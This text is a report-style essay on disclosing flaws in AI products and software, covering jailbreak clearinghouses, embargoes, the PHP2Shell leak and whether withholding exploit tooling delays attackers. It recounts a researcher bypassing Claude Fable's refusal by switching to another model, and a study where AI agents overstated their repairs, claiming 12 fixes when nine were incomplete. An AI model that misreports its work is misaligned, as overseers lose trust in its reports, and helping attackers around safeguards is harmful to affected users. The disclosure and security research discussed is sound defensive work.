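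FLARE-AI opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. According to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an Argentine news report, specialists expect trouble filtering out irrelevant reports and winning the backing of bodies with authority to confirm the relevant ones.

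The system suits the bank's leak better than a biological jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store them, but every recipient still gets a copy. The form refuses submissions of child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and sends people to the proper authorities. Its opening questions don't single out weapons in the same way. Someone with a working jailbreak for a pathogen would be wise to leave the prompts out of the report and ask CERT/CC how to send them.

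### A time limit and an independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to restrict general descriptions only for a limited time and to always allow researchers to notify governments and other affected developers. Under such an agreement, the researcher who found the biological jailbreak might eventually say that she had found a universal jailbreak in one company's model in March, that two other companies' models had the same weakness, and that all three companies had fixed it by May. The public would learn how well the safeguards worked without her revealing much to attackers.

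A time limit works less well for the method. If a weakness is unfamiliar, or affects a model whose weights are public, the method may be as dangerous after a year as on the first day. It makes more sense to set a disclosure date for the facts about the failure and the repair, but not for the prompts and outputs. Someone other than the developer should decide when the method is safe to describe.

One option, proposed for the medium term, is an independent clearinghouse. Like the center that Longpre and Appel proposed, it would pass each report to every affected developer under an embargo. It would also notify the relevant government bodies, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

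The US government already has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes as a voluntary system for handling software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are concerned instead with weaknesses in the models themselves. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

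A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would hold a very dangerous collection of text, and sharing each jailbreak with every developer would multiply the copies. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by testing each jailbreak on the companies' models itself and sending it only to those whose models were vulnerable.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the participating developers to fund the bounties. At OpenAI's top rate of $50,000, a hundred universal jailbreaks would cost $5 million. If many of them combined the same few public techniques, the clearinghouse would need a rule to pay only once for each distinct method. Staff, secure storage and outside specialists would add to the cost, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would pay for them. Developers could pay a fixed annual fee based on their size, so the fee would not rise when the clearinghouse graded a jailbreak as severe. Public money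 would make the clearinghouse more independent of the companies, but they might then worry that whatever they shared would go to regulators.

Persuading developers to join a closed channel may be harder than paying for one. The Forum's members cooperate readily when their own business is at stake. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would share information through the Forum about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models, according to a policy brief by the think tank FDD (2026). A company has less incentive to report a jailbreak in its own model, because the report helps competitors and embarrasses the company. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear regulators, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage, and argues that sharing a finding should not by itself create a duty to report it to the authorities.

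Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an even stronger reason for companies to avoid these reports. Acknowledging one creates a record that the company knew about the danger, which someone it later harms could use in court. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by specifying that receiving a report is not evidence of negligence but ignoring one is.

The Fable 5 suspension gives developers a commercial reason to take part. If an independent body had already graded the Amazon finding, Anthropic could have shown the government that grade as well as its own account, and the government would have had more than one company's report to act on. A developer that expects the same treatment might prefer an annual fee to 19 days without its best model. Publishing repair times could discourage developers from joining, since members would reveal their failures while companies that stayed out would appear to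 have none. The clearinghouse should therefore list the companies that refuse to join, so that customers don't mistake a missing record for a clean one.

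## Whether withholding tooling slows attackers

Authors who withhold prompts and code assume that attackers still have a lot of work to do after learning how an attack works. Limited disclosure protects people only if rebuilding the tool from the description takes skill or time that attackers lack. If anyone with an AI coding agent can rebuild it in an afternoon, keeping the bank researcher's six questions private hampers other researchers but barely delays a thief.

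### The protected period

The protected period runs from publication until someone rebuilds the attack or the developer fixes the weakness, whichever happens first. Withholding the tooling gains this much time, because an attacker who had it could start on the day of publication.

Suppose the bank researcher publishes the mechanism on 30 April, after the developer has repaired the bank's agent. A credit union uses another company's agent with the same fault, and that company needs 63 days to fix it, so the fix arrives on 2 July. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of about 63 days as the software industry's average in a model of AI releases.

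If a thief needs one day to turn the explanation into working questions, the credit union's customers are at risk for 62 days, compared with 63 if she had published the questions too. If the thief needs 100 days, the fix arrives first and the customers are never at risk. Withholding the questions has no benefit at the bank after 30 April because no weakness remains there.

Many people may try to recreate withheld tooling at once, which shortens the time that withholding it protects customers. Suppose 50 people work separately, each needs 100 days on average, and each has the same chance of succeeding every day. The first will succeed after about two days on average (100 divided by 50). If that person keeps the result private, most customers stay safe for a while longer, but posting it online ends the protection for everyone.

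Withholding tooling does not slow attackers who already know the weakness. Gunnar Hellekson, a Red Hat executive, said in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that by some measures attackers exploit bugs seven days before defenders know they exist. Such an average can include only exploited flaws, so it is a poor guide to the typical flaw.

### Evidence from ordinary software

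Most of the evidence about attackers rebuilding withheld tools comes from conventional software. Three cases from 2026 have persuaded some specialists that secrecy no longer delays attackers much.

The first case concerns cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after a proposed fix for a flaw became public, the website of Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain OCaml, began receiving requests that probed for that kind of flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that automated programs are watching public code. Websites receive generic probes all the time, so the timing is only suggestive without a record of the usual rate. Probing for a familiar kind of flaw also takes less work than building a new attack, and the probes don't show that anyone broke in.

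Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence about rebuilding withheld tooling. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his AI agents found the exploit, a working way to use the flaw, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one company's safeguards didn't stop him. But he is an expert who knows OCaml well, and his agents could read the library's code.

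The second case involves React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. After its maintainers released several security fixes, the security analyst Himanshu Anand compared the old code with the new and used a language model to help write an exploit. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, this took 30 minutes, while experienced specialists used to need days. A published fix can apparently reveal the flaw it repairs. However, Anand has more than ten years' experience, and his exploit could only make an application stop responding. The experiment doesn't show what a beginner could do, or how long an exploit that steals data would take.

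In the third case, an embargo on a Linux flaw collapsed within hours. The Record reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim told Linux maintainers about the flaw privately on 30 April. On 7 May, the makers of Linux distributions agreed to keep it secret for five more days. The same day, before any distribution had a fix ready, "an unrelated third party", in Kim's words, published an exploit, and Kim released his own after consulting the maintainers.

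The Decoder attributes the breach to people who discovered the flaw independently. One of them, the pseudonymous SiCk, gave a different account. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), SiCk wrote that their published exploit came from a fix already visible in Linux's public code, after another specialist had pointed out its importance. SiCk had no contact with anyone inside the embargo. The embargo therefore hid only the significance of a change that anyone could read. The case shows how little an embargo protects once the fix is public, but it doesn't show that someone could have built the exploit from a written explanation alone. SiCk doesn't mention using AI.

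### PHP2Shell

A fourth case, from October 2026, has better timing data. PHP2Shell is the nickname for two flaws in PHP that could let an outsider run code on a web server. PHP is the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known. Researchers reported the first flaw on 11 August, and the maintainers planned to release the fix on 21 October.

Information about the PHP2Shell flaws leaked in stages. Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, reports in *PHP2Shell* that the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating without technical details at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. At about 20:00, one of the security companies that had found the flaws mistakenly posted a video of its exploit working. Fastly saw no tools named after PHP2Shell until 03:59 the next morning, about 13 hours after the numbers began circulating and eight hours after the video. By the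 planned release at 14:00, more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools.

These timings are weak evidence that a bare announcement gives attackers little and a demonstration gives them more. Fastly counted only tools that carried the nickname, and it declines to say what prompted them. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon recorded an exploit attempt on 17 October, before either leak. Nobody knows how that attacker learned of the flaws.

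A hint that a bug exists may be enough for skilled people to find it. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) recounts a claim by Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard. He said that after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, his team found the same bugs that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris writes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Lorenc's account concerns specialists looking for flaws in code they could read, and he had a commercial interest in being fast.

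Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it reliably. Yotam Perkal, a researcher at Pluto Security, said in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* that most of the public PHP2Shell exploits, many of them written with AI, didn't work reliably on real systems. A protection that randomizes where programs are loaded in memory hindered them. This is the best evidence in these cases that tooling is still worth withholding, because a researcher who published a dependable exploit would have done the hardest part for attackers. Perkal expected the public exploits to improve.

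Publication also increased the number of attacks, which matters because a flaw does much less damage when only a few attackers know about it. Cloudflare, another company that filters web traffic, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it.

### How much a description is worth

In 2024, Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it was given their public descriptions, and 7%, or one of the 15, when it wasn't. Without the descriptions, the agent still had its tooling but lacked an explanation of each vulnerability, which conceptual-level disclosure supplies.

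Newer agents also succeed on most flaws when they have good information. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 209 publicly known memory flaws and gave them diagnostic output from the crashes. The agents succeeded on 77%, 80% and 96%. These figures don't extend the 2024 result directly, because the tasks differ and the study counted an attack as successful if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw. The study also didn't test the agents on these flaws without the diagnostics.

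The same study also tested whether extra information helps an attacker. In some runs on unpublished flaws, the agent was told where in the code to look. Across seven matched pairs of attacks, the result was better with the hint in one, worse in two and unchanged in four. Seven pairs are far too few to show that hints don't matter, but a gap as large as 87% against 7% would probably have shown up.

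In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to rebuild five published attacks on AI models. The rebuilt attacks averaged 66.5% success when the system worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when it had the original code. The five attacks weren't a random sample, so the gap may be quite different for others. In this sample, leaving out the code made the attacks less effective but didn't prevent them.

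### Why hosted AI products are different

The bank's agent runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can fix it for every customer at once and keep the fix private. In the React and Linux cases, exploit writers learned from public fixes, but a thief can't compare the old and new versions of the bank's agent.

The attacker can't read the agent's code. Unless he can find a similar agent to practise on, he has to test each attempt on the live service, where the developer may notice and close his account.

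Other features of AI products also help the attacker. An attack on an agent may consist of a few ordinary sentences, whereas PHP2Shell exploits had to get past a memory protection. Withholding code also doesn't stop people from finding a flaw themselves. When Anand reported that an online store let anyone complete a purchase for nothing, the store told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. All eleven had found the flaw without a published description. If a flaw in the bank's agent is that easy to find, the protected period may end before the paper appears.

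Some weaknesses of AI products, such as jailbreaks and memorized conversations, may have no practical fix. If the developer can't repair a weakness, the benefit of withholding attack tools depends entirely on how long attackers take to rebuild them.

### Four kinds of case

The table sorts cases by whether a fix is possible and how much work rebuilding takes.

| | Rebuilding is cheap | Rebuilding is expensive |
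|---|---|---|
| **A fix is possible** | The leak through the bank agent's document search. Keep even the mechanism private until the fix is in place, then publish everything. | PHP2Shell. Publish the mechanism with the fix, and release a reliable exploit only after most users have installed it. |
| **No fix is possible** | The simple phrases that make Mamba models lose earlier text. Publish everything if the possible harm is modest, and nothing beyond the fact of the failure if it is catastrophic. | Models altered to ignore marked passages of text. Publish the method and detection tools, and give the models only to approved applicants. |

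For the left-hand column, authors mainly have to decide when to publish, and for the right-hand column, how much detail to include.

A flaw that is hard to exploit without the withheld tooling can become easy to exploit even if nobody publishes anything more about it. An attack that takes a specialist a month today may take an amateur an afternoon with next year's models. A paper that justifies withholding tooling by the effort needed to rebuild it should therefore estimate that effort and give a date for checking the estimate again.

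It can also be uncertain whether a weakness is fixable. A developer may call it unfixable because the repair would be expensive or would make the product less useful. The bank's developer could cut off the agent's access to old letters within an hour, though some customers would be unhappy. A researcher shouldn't accept permanent secrecy until the developer has explained why a drastic measure like that wouldn't work.

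### Attack and repair on flaws nobody has published

The protected period also depends on how quickly and how well developers repair their products. Heldt and colleagues tested this on five pieces of software with flaws that had no public advisory or fix. Four had flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a variant they constructed. AI agents tried to exploit each flaw in some runs and to repair it in others. Predefined programs scored the results from 0 to 1.

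Repair scored higher than attack in two of the five cases, by 0.500 to 0.333 and 0.379 to 0.324. Attack scored higher in the other three, and in two of those every repair scored zero. Scores also varied by agent. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600 on attack and 0.217 on repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133 and 0.233. A repair had to stop the exploit and keep the software working, which is a stricter standard, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The researchers also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample.

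Many repairs did not end the danger. In each of 117 rounds, a defending agent changed the code, and an attacking agent that could read the change then responded. The attacker won 115 rounds, although a repair that broke the software also counted as a win for the attacker. In a separate analysis of 524 intervals between code changes, the first exploit had stopped working in every interval, but another exploit still worked in 92 (about 18%). Agents also overstated their success. They claimed to have completed 12 repairs on the unpublished flaws, but nine of these received less than full marks.

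A developer that tests only the reported attack can announce a fix while customers are still at risk. The bank researcher guards against this by holding back two questions for the retest. If she publishes the mechanism as soon as the developer announces a repair, and the repair blocks only the wording she reported, she will have helped thieves find other wording that still works.

Heldt and colleagues faced the same decision about their own paper and withheld the source code, exploit instructions, repairs and full logs of the agents' actions. They also replaced the names of the weakness types with numbers. They released anonymized results and the scripts that turn them into the published tables. Readers can check the arithmetic but can't rerun the experiment without controlled access, which the researchers invite them to request. The researchers limited the release because the disclosures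 were unfinished and because future models might learn the solutions from the published tasks, which would spoil the test.

### Models of release decisions

Economists modelled the timing of disclosure long before AI agents could write exploits. In a model by Arora and colleagues, which Landolt and colleagues summarize, a coordinator chooses how long to keep a vulnerability secret and the developer chooses when to release a fix. The best deadline in the model is long enough for the developer to write the fix but short enough to make the developer start.

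According to Landolt and colleagues, withholding works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, developers fix it before others rediscover it, and turning a released fix into an exploit takes longer than installing the fix. They argue that AI now weakens all three conditions. They also cite another model, by Canann, in which attackers seek profit and users may not install the fix. In that model, disclosure helps only if attackers could exploit the flaw cheaply anyway and enough users install the fix.

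Landolt and colleagues' model concerns the release of AI models rather than papers. An AI company decides when defenders and attackers get its newest model, and then the two sides race. Each week, each side attempts one step and succeeds with a fixed probability. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender must find the flaw, write, test and release a fix, and then wait for users to install it. Once the fix is out, the attacker can also try to work backwards from it.

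If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers put the attacker's two probabilities at 0.31 and 0.26, so an exploit takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender's first three steps have probabilities of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.37, and releasing the fix takes one more week, so the defender needs about 10.2 weeks. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker finishes about three weeks before the defender.

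If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's probabilities fall to 0.22 and 0.14. An exploit then takes about 11.7 weeks, and the defender finishes first. In a calculation for two vulnerabilities, the best policy gave defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks and reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

The weekly probabilities are the weakest part because nobody measured them. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from test results. The 24-week figure also depends on an assumed cost of delay, and for a single vulnerability the typical answer was 12 weeks. A shorter route to an exploit doesn't guarantee that the attacker finishes first. With the probabilities for GPT-4o, an older model, the defender would finish in about 35 weeks and the attacker in 39.

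Under the model, sharing a tool with defenders before releasing it to the public still gives them a lead, which they wouldn't have if everyone received it at once or nobody received it. The bank researcher already does a version of this by giving the developer four questions in March and other companies a description in April. But withholding a tool doesn't take away an attacker's AI model, so the lead is probably smaller than the one in the calculation.

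When Landolt and colleagues also varied each probability, the defender's speed in testing and writing fixes had the largest effect on how often attacks succeeded, and the attacker's speed in copying a released fix had the smallest. If users could all install a fix within about two weeks, attackers had no reason to copy it. A developer that updates a hosted agent for everyone at once is well within that limit. For such a product, a researcher may protect more people by helping the developer test its fix than by leaving details out of her paper.

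### Shorter embargoes or closer coordination

Some maintainers have responded by keeping flaws secret for less time. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its limit from the usual 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026). Michael Catanzaro, who ran its security tracking, said that maintainers usually fix a valid flaw within weeks or leave it until the deadline, so the longer period mostly added delay. Linux kernel developers go further and immediately disclose reports that appear to come from AI, reasoning that attackers can probably find the same flaws.

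Catanzaro considered the kernel's rule too harsh, because it could push maintainers to rush a fix. He also noted that reporters rarely admit to using AI, so anyone applying the rule has to guess. In the bank case, the researcher reported the leak on 1 March and the developer repaired it on 10 April. If the repair date had stayed the same, immediate disclosure would have left customers at risk for 40 days, and a 30-day limit for 10. Either might have made the developer work faster.

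Developers also have more reports to deal with, and a shorter embargo helps only where someone has time to respond. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three quarters contained something worth examining. Hellekson estimates that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to install a critical fix.

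Other specialists want to keep embargoes and manage them better. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI cannot replace a process built on human trust. A Spanish article with the same title, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), lists what people still have to do after an AI finds a flaw, such as confirming it, judging its real impact and advising those who run the software. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, from the website protection company Akamai, blames the PHP2Shell scramble on participants who raced to publish first and defends withholding technical details until the fix is out.

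OpenAI has proposed a more detailed plan, based on its part in the PHP response. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix.
2. Affected organizations get an early start on their own preparations.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Maintainers widen the circle to more distributors and operators.
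5. After the release, responders publish guidance and help people install the fix.

Each participant receives only the detail its job requires, from signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers use it, or if a public fix reveals too much.

Each added participant raises the chance of a leak. If each organization independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 30 leaks is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. With 100 organizations, it's about 63%. Moussouris contrasts PHP2Shell with a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. The makers of the affected software disguised the flaw in their fixes, Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate, and the details stayed secret for 13 days after the fixes came out. Moussouris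 thinks the research community is now too large for such a request to work.

PHP2Shell offers evidence for both sides. The secret largely held for ten weeks while the maintainers repaired every supported version, which the kernel's rule would not have allowed. It then got out in less than a day, once many people knew that a release was coming. For a flaw in software that thousands of organizations install themselves, telling a small group first and keeping the final stage short looks like the best compromise. The bank agent's flaw needs less coordination, because at first only the developer, the bank and CERT/CC need to know.

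### Measurements that would settle the question

None of these cases measures how long withholding tooling delays attacks on deployed AI systems. Researchers could test this experimentally with flaws they have already reported privately. They would load isolated copies of the affected agents with invented customer records and recruit both beginners and professionals. Each participant would get a current AI model and, at random, a bare announcement of the flaw, an explanation of its mechanism, or the full tooling. The researchers would then record how long each participant took to make the agent reveal a planted canary.

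With about 40 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 80% succeeding within a day, at the usual 5% significance level. The flaws would have to be unpublished so that the AI models couldn't have learned the answers, and the researchers should draw them at random from all the reports a developer has received. Otherwise they would probably pick the most interesting ones, and the result would have the same limit as the figures from the five chosen attacks.

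An experiment can't show whether real attackers would bother to rebuild withheld tooling. Amazon detected the early PHP2Shell attempt with a decoy server, and researchers could likewise set up decoy bank agents with invented customers and canary account numbers. They would record attempts for several weeks before a paper appeared, to establish the usual rate, and continue afterwards. Comparing papers that included tooling with papers that explained only the mechanism would show how much sooner attacks followed when tooling was published. Researchers decide what to withhold partly by how dangerous the flaw is, so the comparison would be fair only between flaws of similar severity.

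Developers would have to report how long a fix takes, counting until the product correctly handles questions its engineers haven't seen. Researchers would also need to measure how much withholding tooling hinders defenders, for example by having one team build a filter from a description of the mechanism alone and another build one from the full tooling, then testing both filters on the same new attacks.

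If beginners with an AI model typically rebuild an attack from its mechanism within a day, and developers take 40 days to repair the weakness, withholding only the tooling delays attackers by about a day. Authors should then keep the whole finding private until the repair and publish everything afterwards. If rebuilding takes beginners three months, authors can safely explain the weakness early and withhold the tooling until the repair. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement with each new generation of AI models, since a 2026 result could be wrong by the time a paper written in 2027 reaches its readers.
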